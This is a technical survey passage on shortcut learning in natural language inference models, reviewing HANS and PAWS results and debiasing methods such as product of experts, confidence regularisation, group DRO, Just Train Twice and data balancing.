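Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that better pretrained models do better on HANS without any correction for the cue. They fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI for up to 20 passes over the data and averaged five runs of each. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS as a whole.

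| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. Tu and colleagues suspected that the better models were learning from the few training examples that contradict the cue, and that more pretraining text alone did not explain their results. They counted 727 pairs in MultiNLI that are not entailments although every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues had found only 261, but even 727 pairs are just 0.2% of the training data.

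They tested this by sorting all contradiction and neutral pairs by word overlap, removing increasing numbers of those with the most overlap, and fine-tuning the models again. Removing equal numbers of random examples made no difference on HANS. Once they had removed the 6.4% with the most overlap, most pretrained models did no better than guessing, like models without pretraining. RoBERTa large did slightly better. The removed examples included far more than the 727 pairs with complete overlap, so pairs with partial overlap may also have helped the models.

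A second experiment removed far fewer examples. The task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the cue was word overlap, since questions with the same words usually have the same meaning. The test set, PAWS, contains exceptions such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". BERT, trained on this task and several related datasets at once, scored 45.9% on PAWS. Removing 228 counterexamples from about 364,000 training pairs lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Removing 727 counterexamples to the overlap cue from one of the related datasets lowered the score no more than removing random examples did, so the useful counterexamples were those in the data for the task itself.

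These results fit the worked example in the first section, where a model stops following a cue once its reading of the sentences becomes more reliable than the cue. Pretraining improves the reading, but the model still needs exceptions to learn when the cue fails, and how many it needs depends on the cue. Models trained directly on HANS examples soon reached 100%, but those trained on about 12,000 PAWS examples struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences are more than twice as long on average and grammatically more complex, which probably explains why better pretraining helped much less on PAWS, where every model in the table stayed below 43% when trained on the question task alone.

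Longer training also helped. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also reports much better HANS scores after more than ten passes. Developers who stop training when average accuracy levels off would miss this gain, but it doesn't extend to every cue. Sagawa and colleagues found practically the same worst-group accuracy for negation words after three passes as after twenty.

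Models much larger than BERT still make the HANS mistake. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MultiNLI. Both reached at least 92% on MultiNLI and 99% on the HANS entailments, but only 39% and 45% on the other HANS pairs. Those scores are well above BERT's 4% to 16% but still below chance. The small training set may be part of the reason, because it contains few exceptions to the shortcut. Size alone does not seem to fix the problem, since *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that the much larger GPT-3 does about as well on HANS as RoBERTa when both are fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

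### When two features predict the label equally well

If the training data contain no exceptions to the cue, the loss cannot favour the task over the cue, and which one is learned depends on the model. Gao and colleagues built such a case from 200 arithmetic examples. In each example, the answer equals both the first input plus two and the second input minus two. The two rules can disagree on other inputs. For 17 and 5, the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule on 65.3% of the test examples and the second on 34.7%.

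When two features are equally predictive, image models tend to favour the one that a simple classifier could more easily read from the network before training, according to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). For language models, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a 2021 finding that a feature's influence on decisions can be predicted from how easily it can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it.

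Researchers have since measured this preference, which they call "feature strength", for 37 features of text. In one example, the model learned to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose, so language and code predicted the label equally well. The researchers then tested it on English passages containing code and on Spanish prose, where the two features predict opposite labels, and the model classified the passages by language. They ran 1,326 such tests with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, covering 663 pairs of features in both possible combinations.

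They measured the result of each contest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. A single number s for each feature predicted the average result fairly well:

$$\text{margin of } A \text{ over } B \approx s_A - s_B$$

The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one a classifier will learn, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. With strengths estimated from all other pairs, the formula was right in 92.4% of cases. Features that affect the whole text, such as its language or the use of digits in place of letters, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect them could easily learn something else.

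The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing the model. The formula worked even better for probes, at 96.5%, but the features ranked in only partly the same order as for fine-tuned models (rank correlation 0.63). For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it shifts the activations averaged over the passage. Fine-tuned models gave much more weight to small marks, such as a single random string. Telling the model which feature to use usually moved a fine-tuned classifier towards that feature but hardly affected a probe. Because of these differences, a probe is a poor guide to which shortcut fine-tuning will produce.

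*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) supports this with two cues planted in film reviews. One put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and the other added "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" according to the label. When 99% of the training examples had the capitals cue, Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on unaltered sentences was 60.2%, compared with 91.8% after training without it. With the speaker cue, accuracy was still 84.2%, although probes could easily detect that cue in the activations.

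Giving each feature a single strength is still a simplification. When happy passages were also confident and sad ones hesitant, the fine-tuned model learned mood, but when happy passages were hesitant and sad ones confident, it learned confidence. When two features had similar strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly everything, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned. An AI system did most of this work, and the researcher who wrote it up thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, though not the overall picture.

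The effect of adding exceptions to the training data depended on how many there were, not on their share of the data. More data of the same kind may therefore help, even though the averages in the first section stay the same.

### Only the cues someone thought to test

HANS tests three rules that its creators already suspected models of using. A model that passes may still rely on negation words, the length of the hypothesis or a cue that nobody has noticed. The differences between HANS and PAWS led Tu and colleagues to warn that progress on one such test may not carry over to another, even when both concern word overlap. Contrast sets are broader because experts edit whatever they consider important to the task, but they include only the changes those experts thought of. Gardner and colleagues therefore write that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", meaning that they can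 reveal a problem in a model but cannot show that it has none.

A model that can do a task without a cue may still use cues when they are present. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on new NLI pairs, some in the style of MultiNLI and some without its best-known cues. All eight models were 93% to 98% accurate on the pairs without those cues. The researchers then deleted every noun, which removes much of what a person would need to answer. The models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs, but only 37% to 57% on the others. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", the seven models they tested did better on the pairs without the cues. The models appear to be able to use such cues when other information is missing, but tests on altered sentences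 don't measure how much they use them on intact ones.

Automated counterfactual tests, which researchers developed from 2022 onwards, reduce the work of checking many cues, but a person or program still has to propose each cue first.

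## 2019 to 2021: training against a model that knows only the cue

Adding HANS-style pairs to the training data stopped BERT from relying on the overlap shortcut, but this approach needs new examples for every cue. In 2019, three research groups changed the training objective instead of the data. Each group trained a deliberately limited cue-only model to predict the label from the cue, then trained a main model to learn what the cue does not explain.

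The cue-only model can take any form as long as it can't do the real task. For word overlap, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a linear classifier with five measurements of how closely the hypothesis repeats the premise, such as the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, also tried a BERT classifier that sees only the hypothesis, thus using the partial-input baseline for training rather than auditing.

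### Product of experts

The main model gives each label k a probability p, and the cue-only model gives it a probability b. A product of experts multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k \, b_k}{\sum_j p_j \, b_j}$$

Training minimises the negative log of the combined probability of the right label. Clark et al. and He et al. train the cue-only model first and then freeze it. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train both models at once but stop the cue-only model's loss from changing any parts they share. All three groups use only the main model at test time.

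Suppose the main model gives each of three labels a probability of one third. The combined probabilities are then those of the cue-only model. The gradient in the table shows how strongly an example pushes up the main model's score for the right label (the number it computes before converting to a probability). It equals the combined probability of the right label minus one, where ordinary training would use the main model's own probability.

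| | Cue-only model gives the right label 0.9 | Cue-only model gives the right label 0.05 | Ordinary training, either example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability used in the loss | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Loss | 0.11 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| Gradient on the right label's score | −0.10 | −0.95 | −0.67 |

Ordinary training weights the two examples equally. With the product of experts, the gradient from the example that contradicts the cue is 9.5 times as large as the gradient from the one that the cue explains. It also stays large after the main model has learned to answer that example. If the main model gives the right label 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, while the cue-only model gives 0.9 to a wrong label, the gradient is −0.70, compared with −0.20 in ordinary training.

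This works only if the cue-only model's confidence is about right. In the worked example of the first section, "never" occurs in 475 contradictions and 25 entailments. If the main model starts by giving each of two labels 50%, ordinary training pushes it towards "contradiction" with a total force of 237.5 (475 × 0.5) and towards "entailment" with 12.5 (25 × 0.5), so it learns the cue. If a cue-only model gives "contradiction" 95%, the forces become 475 × 0.05 and 25 × 0.95. Both are 23.75, so they cancel and the main model doesn't learn the cue. At 80% confidence the main model would still learn the cue, and at 99% it would start to learn the opposite. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, proved that inaccurate confidence can damage the correction and found that existing cue-only models had inaccurate confidence. Calibrating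 these models first improved the main model's accuracy on test sets that counter the cue, both for NLI and for checking claims against evidence.

The method also needs training examples in which the cue is wrong. He et al. added a label name to the start of each SNLI hypothesis and varied how often it was correct. When it was correct about 90% of the time, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy on test data with random label names, while corrected models lost about 5 at most. When it was always correct, all models did no better than guessing. A perfect cue-only model reduces every gradient to zero, so the main model learns nothing.

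### Three variants

The product of experts assumes that, among examples with the same label, the cue is independent of everything else in the text. Clark and colleagues built a version of MultiNLI that breaks this assumption. In 80% of the examples, a token at the start of the hypothesis usually matched the label. In the other 20%, the token was random and the hypothesis ended with a "1". The cue-only model was given only the first token, so it relied on that token even when it was random. The main model learned from the "1" when to cancel the cue-only model's answer. When tested without the cue-only model, it therefore gave the label indicated by the random token an average probability of only 22.5%, compared with a third for an unaffected model.

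Their remedy, the learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how much weight the cue-only model gets in each example:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x) \log b\big)$$

The learned-mixin computes the weight g, which can't be negative, from the main model's last hidden layer. A weight of 1 gives the product of experts, and a weight of 0 turns off the cue-only model. On the data with the "1", accuracy with randomised cues was 63.2% without correction, 71.9% with the product of experts and 75.8% with the learned-mixin. But the main model can set g near zero everywhere and learn the cue itself, which happened on a reading-comprehension dataset. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this. They had to tune its strength on the test set, so results with the penalty are probably too favourable.

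Example reweighting multiplies each example's ordinary loss by one minus the probability that the cue-only model assigns to the right label. In the three-label example, the weights are 0.1 and 0.95. Because the method doesn't combine the two models' predictions, the main model has nothing to cancel. Debiased focal loss, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues propose, raises the weight to a power, usually 2, to suppress examples with the cue more strongly. Reweighting helps little when a cue only rules out one label. Clark and colleagues planted such a cue, and their cue-only model gave the right label a probability of about 50% in almost every example. The weights were therefore nearly equal, and accuracy rose only from 68.1% to 70.4%, compared with 77.3% for the product of experts.

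Both methods lose accuracy on ordinary data because the main model learns little from examples that the cue explains. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, designed confidence regularisation to keep those examples in use:

1. Train a cue-only model, and record the probability β that it gives the right label in each example.
2. Train a "teacher", a model of the same design as the main model, on the average loss.
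3. Raise the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescale them to add up to one.
4. Train the main model to reproduce these softened probabilities instead of the original labels.

If the teacher gives the right label 98% and the other two 1% each, a β of 0.9 lowers the target for the right label to 44%. That is still the highest of the three targets, so the main model still learns from the example, but it is no longer rewarded for near-certainty. A β of 0.05 lowers the target only slightly, to 97.5%.

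### Results on HANS and MultiNLI

The table gives results for BERT base, the standard model for such comparisons at the time. The cue-only models all used word overlap.

| Source | Training method | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Average loss | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| | Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| | Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% |
| | Learned-mixin with penalty | 84.0% | 66.2% |
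| | Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Average loss | 84.5% | 61.9% |
| | Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3% |
| | Debiased focal loss | 84.0% | 69.3% |
| Utama and colleagues | Average loss | 84.3% | 61.1% |
| | Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 69.1% |

The best corrections gained 7 to 8 points on HANS, and only confidence regularisation did so without losing accuracy on MultiNLI. Tu and colleagues gained somewhat more on HANS by replacing BERT base with BERT large, without any correction.

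The averages hide a trade-off between the two halves of HANS. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) report that Clark and colleagues' product-of-experts model scored 64.7% on the entailments and 71.2% on the other pairs, compared with 98.1% and 26.7% for their own uncorrected BERT. The corrected model's average is still well above 50%, so it was doing more than switching its default answer.

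Some of the gains also have little to do with the cue. When Utama et al. trained the main model on the teacher's unscaled probabilities, with no cue-only model, it still reached 64.4% on HANS, so about 3 of the 8 points came from imitating a teacher. He et al. report large gains for BERT on the HANS pairs that are not entailments, but they trained the corrected models for eight passes and the uncorrected one for four. Tu et al. later found that longer training alone improves HANS scores. The extra training might explain why He et al. also got large gains with a hypothesis-only cue model, which has no information about word overlap. When Karimi Mahabadi et al. used a hypothesis-only cue model, HANS accuracy fell from 61.9% to 60.4%.

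Confidence regularisation has less effect when most of the training data contain the cue. In the question-pair dataset from the previous section, the overlap model was right and more than 80% confident on 53% of training examples, compared with 12% in MultiNLI. On PAWS pairs with different meanings, confidence regularisation raised accuracy only from 9.8% to 19.8%, while the product of experts raised it to 49.9%. But on pairs with the same meaning, the product of experts lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 71.0%, while confidence regularisation lowered it only to 91.0%.

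### Dropping the need to name the cue

All these methods correct only for the cue that someone builds into the cue-only model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues could correct for hypothesis cues and word overlap together with two cue-only models, but a developer with a new dataset may not know about either cue. In 2020, two groups replaced the hand-built cue-only model with an ordinary model too weak to learn much beyond the cues.

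In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) replaced the cue-only model with a weak copy of BERT trained on little data. They had planted a cue in MultiNLI and found that BERT learned it early in training, reaching 100% accuracy where the cue was right and almost 0% where it was wrong. For the real task, they trained the weak model on 2,000 examples for three passes and used its predictions on the remaining training data. They chose these settings so that this model would be right on 60% to 70% of unseen examples and highly confident on more than 90%.

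With this model, the product of experts reached 68.5% on HANS, slightly more than with a hand-built overlap model, but accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%. As the arithmetic above shows, an overconfident cue-only model pushes the main model away from the cue-only model's answers even when they are right, which probably explains part of the loss. Utama and colleagues recovered 1.2 points on MultiNLI by gradually reducing the weak model's influence during training, but lost 1.7 points on HANS. When they reduced its influence to zero on the question-pair task, the main model relied on the shortcut again.

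Sanh and colleagues instead limited the model's size. Their weak model was TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, compared with BERT base's 110 million. They trained it on all of MultiNLI, then examined 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of these, it had predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43% it had predicted "entailment" for a pair with high word overlap. TinyBERT had learned both of these known cues even though the researchers had not specified either one in its training.

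| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailments | HANS, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT alone | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, average loss | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, product of experts with TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

Later versions changed the source of the weak predictions. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, take them from the main model's early layers. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) trains a separate small model for each label and reports a HANS score 1.4 points higher than the best earlier method's. Just Train Twice, a method for improving worst-group accuracy, also uses an early model's errors to decide which examples to emphasise. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces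 Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) returns to the original formula.

### When a weak model is a poor substitute

These methods assume that a weak model learns the cues and little else. If it also learns the task, the correction removes useful information along with the cues. This happened when Sanh and colleagues used a weak model with 41 million parameters. The main model scored 97% on HANS non-entailment pairs, but only 3% on entailment pairs and 28% on MultiNLI, which is below chance. It had apparently learned to contradict the weak model.

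The opposite failure occurs when the weak model misses the cue. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves for a small network that early predictions depend almost entirely on the cue if the cue is much less noisy than the feature that defines the task. There is no such guarantee for a subtle cue. In controlled experiments, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (*Complexity Matters*, 2024) found that networks do not always learn the cue and the task in separate phases, which they call a limitation of methods that rely on early learning. A weak model can also fail to train. Utama and colleagues trained ten on different samples of MultiNLI, and one never did better than guessing, though a developer would easily notice that.

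Even a weak model that does follow the cue may predict the main model's behavior poorly. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2021) compared the two kinds of model on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. The weak model did not predict the main model's behavior on about a third to a half of the examples, and the two based their decisions on clearly different parts of the text. Reducing the weight of every example the weak model solves therefore wastes training data.

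### The cue becomes easier to read inside the model

A main model that does better on HANS may still represent the cue internally. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) removed the final classifier from corrected models and trained a linear probe on the internal representation of each sentence pair. The probe predicted, for example, whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They measured compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the answers without the representation divided by the number needed with it. Higher compression means that the cue is easier to extract from the representation.

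For word overlap in MultiNLI, compression was 1.9 in the pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 3.6 and 4.9 in the corrected models. Yet all the corrected models did better on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads. Strengthening the correction in debiased focal loss also made the cue easier to read. Across methods, models in which the cue was easier to read tended to improve more on the challenge sets in six of seven comparisons, but each comparison covered only six to eight models.

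The results show that a model can stop following a cue while still representing it. They do not show that the corrected models still follow the cue. A model may need to detect complete word overlap to handle such pairs correctly, and Mendelson and Belinkov write that greater readability is "not necessarily a bad trait". In their models, greater readability and better answers to hard examples did not always occur together. After confidence regularisation on SNLI, overlap was slightly harder to read than after ordinary fine-tuning (4.2 against 4.6), while accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs rose from 48.4% to 62.0%. For negation words in MultiNLI, the cue became easier to read in some models whose answers to hard examples did not improve.

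To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can decode, researchers have to change the representation and check whether the model's answers change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this for true-or-false answers, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed the model's answers much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

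A readable cue may still matter later, because further fine-tuning on data with the same cue could make the final classifier use it again. Qiu and colleagues found that networks retain the cue even after they have fully learned the task. They argue that retraining only the last layer can remove a shortcut because the network already has the features it needs for the task.

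## 2019 to 2023: training for the worst group and retraining the last layer

The methods in the previous section use a second model to correct for a cue. Developers who know which group each training example belongs to can instead train directly for worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues did this in 2019 with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group rather than the mean loss over all examples.

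### Group DRO

The objective averages the loss within each group and takes the largest of these averages:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Group size therefore no longer matters. In the worked example of the first section, group DRO selects the model that compares the sentences, whose loss is 0.33 in every group, over the model that checks only for "never", whose loss is 3.0 on the exceptions.

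One could minimise this objective by finding the worst group at each step and training on it alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings, so theirs moves from group to group gradually. It gives each group a weight q, with the weights adding up to one, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example from it.
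2. Multiply that group's weight by a factor that grows with the example's loss.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Update the model on the example, multiplying the usual step by the group's weight.

The factor in step 2 is exponential, with a step size η that controls how fast the weights move:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \, e^{\eta \ell}$$

Suppose the model relies on "never", the four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, and η is 0.1. The algorithm draws an entailment with "never", which has a loss of 3.0. The group's weight rises to 0.25 × e^0.3, or 0.337, and the sum of the weights rises to 1.087. Dividing by the sum gives this group a weight of 0.310 and the other three 0.230 each. If the algorithm had drawn an ordinary contradiction, with a loss of 0.05, that group's weight would have risen only to 0.251.

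If the losses stayed the same, ten draws from every group would give each group of exceptions a weight of 0.475 and each ordinary group a weight of 0.025, the reverse of their shares of the data. In real training, the losses on the exceptions fall as the model improves on them, so their weights grow more slowly and another group's weight can overtake theirs.

The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Its main drawback is that it needs a group label for every training example, though not at test time. A program can supply these labels for negation words by searching the hypotheses, but people had to read the comments in CivilComments to label identities.

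Giving each group a fixed weight is simpler than group DRO but worked less well on MultiNLI. When Sagawa and colleagues drew from all six groups equally often, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for average-loss training and 77.7% for group DRO. Training seemed to overemphasise the rarest group at the expense of the others. They also proved that suitable fixed weights always exist if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, but a neural network's loss is not convex. In their counterexample with two data points, group DRO finds a solution where neither loss exceeds 0.6, while any fixed weighting is minimised where one of the losses is 1.0.

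### Why large networks need early stopping

Group DRO at first gave almost no benefit on MultiNLI. The table shows BERT's accuracy after twenty passes over the training data and after Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early.

| Training | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data | Average, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, twenty passes | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO, twenty passes | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
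| Average loss, stopped early | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

A network that fits every training example has a loss near zero in every group. The largest group loss and the mean loss are therefore also near zero, so the same network nearly minimizes both objectives. The remaining difference between groups is in how well the model handles new examples, which neither objective measures.

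With early stopping, group DRO and average-loss training again produce different results. The model can't fit every training example, and under average-loss training the errors fall in the small groups. Group DRO was 4.7 points more accurate than average-loss training on the worst group's training examples and 11.7 points more accurate on its test examples, but its average test accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

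On images, a strong penalty on large weights worked about as well as early stopping. With such a penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, compared with 21.3% for average-loss training. The same kind of penalty did not help BERT on the text dataset MultiNLI, and sometimes made it worse.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This puts more weight on small groups during training, because a model is more likely to memorise them. In MultiNLI, the term would be 6.7 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but they did not run the same comparison on MultiNLI.

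### Just Train Twice

To avoid labelling the groups in the training data, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used the mistakes of a first model as a stand-in for the rare groups:

1. Train a model on the average loss for a small number of passes.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, which form the "error set".
3. Repeat each example in the error set λ times, and keep one copy of all the others.
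4. Train a new model on the enlarged dataset, again on the average loss.

Training of the first model has to stop early, because after enough passes the model would memorise the exceptions and the error set would be empty. In the worked example, a first model that relies on "never" misclassifies the 50 exceptions. With λ = 19, the 25 entailments with "never" become 475, as many as the contradictions with "never", so the word no longer predicts the label.

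| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 67.9% | 82.4% | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

Just Train Twice closed 95% of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO on CivilComments, but only 48% on MultiNLI, where it also lowered average accuracy by almost four points. Group DRO may have been at a disadvantage on CivilComments because it cannot handle overlapping groups. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it on four groups, defined by the label and by whether a comment mentions any identity, and tested it on the usual 16.

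The make-up of the error sets helps explain the difference. On MultiNLI the worst group was neutral pairs with a negation word. The error set contained 67% of these pairs, but they made up only 2.2% of it, compared with 1.0% of the training data. These figures imply that the error set held about 30% of all training examples. Roughly 96% of those examples had no negation word, according to Liu and colleagues' group breakdown, so on this dataset the method mostly repeats examples that are hard for other reasons.

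On CivilComments, the error set contained 97% of the worst group and, by the same arithmetic, made up about 11% of the training data. Toxic comments also make up 11% of the data. If the first model had labeled nearly every comment non-toxic, the error set would consist mainly of toxic comments, and the second stage would amount to giving the toxic label more weight. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments.

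Keeping the error set fixed seems to improve worst-group accuracy. CVaR DRO, another method without group labels, reselects the highest-loss examples at each step and minimises the loss on those alone. Its worst-group accuracy was only 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. When Liu and colleagues recomputed their own error set on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% if they did so every ten passes and 88.6% if they did so every fifty.

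The examples a model gets wrong also include mislabeled ones, which Just Train Twice then repeats many times in training. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tested this by adding random wrong labels to two image datasets. Its method gives extra weight only to sets of examples that a simple rule can pick out, which excludes random errors. It did much better than Just Train Twice on the noisy data. The same problem could affect text, since nobody rechecked the MultiNLI training labels.

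### Group labels for choosing the settings

Just Train Twice still needs group labels, but only for validation. Developers have to choose the number of passes for the first model and the value of λ, and Liu and colleagues chose both by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they instead used average accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on the image dataset Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour. The 40.6% on CelebA is lower than the 47.2% that average-loss training reached with well-chosen settings.

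The labelled set can be small. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the validation set (119 pictures) was enough to reach 86.9%, but a twentieth gave only 76.0%. The harder requirement is that someone must know about the cue before labelling any groups. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it also applies to the other methods in this section.

### The challenge from simple balancing

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked how much of the improvement comes from correcting unequal numbers of examples. They compared group DRO and Just Train Twice with four simple baselines. Two balance the classes (the labels), and two balance the groups. In each pair, one baseline discards examples until every class or group is the size of the smallest (subsampling), and the other keeps all the examples but draws more often from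 the smaller classes or groups (upsampling). They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, and the table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over five runs of the best combination.

| Method | Group labels for training? | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | No | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Class upsampling | No | 68.0% | 67.5% |
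| Class subsampling | No | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Group upsampling | Yes | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0% | 69.9% |

On CivilComments, the simple methods do as well as the elaborate ones. Class upsampling matches Just Train Twice. Both forms of group balancing score slightly higher than group DRO, but the differences among these three methods are not statistically significant.

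MultiNLI is the exception, with group DRO 8.4 points ahead of the next method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for a cue that appears in only a small part of the data. Group subsampling reduces each of the six groups to 1,521 pairs, which leaves 9,126 of 206,175, or 4%. This removes the link between negation and contradiction but leaves the model very little data for learning the rest of the task. Surprisingly, group subsampling still matched average-loss training on the full dataset. Group DRO can give the rare groups more weight without discarding any data.

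The MultiNLI column also shows how much such scores vary by chance. The three labels are about equally common, so class subsampling removes only 309 pairs and class upsampling changes almost nothing. Both methods are nearly identical to average-loss training, yet the three scores range from 64.9% to 68.0%. Differences of up to about three points on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. Group DRO's lead is much larger, and its score agrees with the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues had found.

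Liu and colleagues reported 72.6% on MultiNLI for Just Train Twice, but Idrissi and colleagues later got 67.5%, no better than average-loss training. The two groups searched different settings, which may explain the five-point difference, but a gain that depends so much on the search is hard to rely on.

Idrissi and colleagues also repeated the test of choosing settings by average accuracy, this time including the text datasets. Over all four datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 19.7 points for Just Train Twice, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for group subsampling. The best and worst methods in the comparison differed by only 10.9 points on average. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing settings than for training.

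They advise trying group subsampling first. It took a median of 5 minutes per pass, compared with 39 for group DRO and 74 for Just Train Twice. It also depends much less on early stopping and similar restraints on training. Without them, its worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 12 for group upsampling and 10.3 for group DRO. The reason is much the same as why group DRO failed after twenty passes. Giving an example extra weight has little effect once the network fits it perfectly, whereas removing an example prevents the network from learning from it at all.

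### Class balancing can wear off

Class upsampling needs no group labels during training, but its benefit may not last. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments for much longer than usual, until it fitted the training data almost completely. With class upsampling, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training, until it was no better than without any balancing. Multiplying the loss on the rarer class, which has the same effect on average, led to the same drop. The pattern also appeared on CelebA.

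CivilComments has 7.85 harmless comments for every toxic one, so upsampling shows the model each toxic comment about eight times as often as each harmless one. LaBonte and colleagues think the model memorises the rarest toxic comments instead of learning from them. They did not stop training early, but they note that well-timed early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. This would reconcile their result with the 67.5% that Idrissi and colleagues reported, since that study used group labels to choose the best stopping point, which a developer without such labels would not know.

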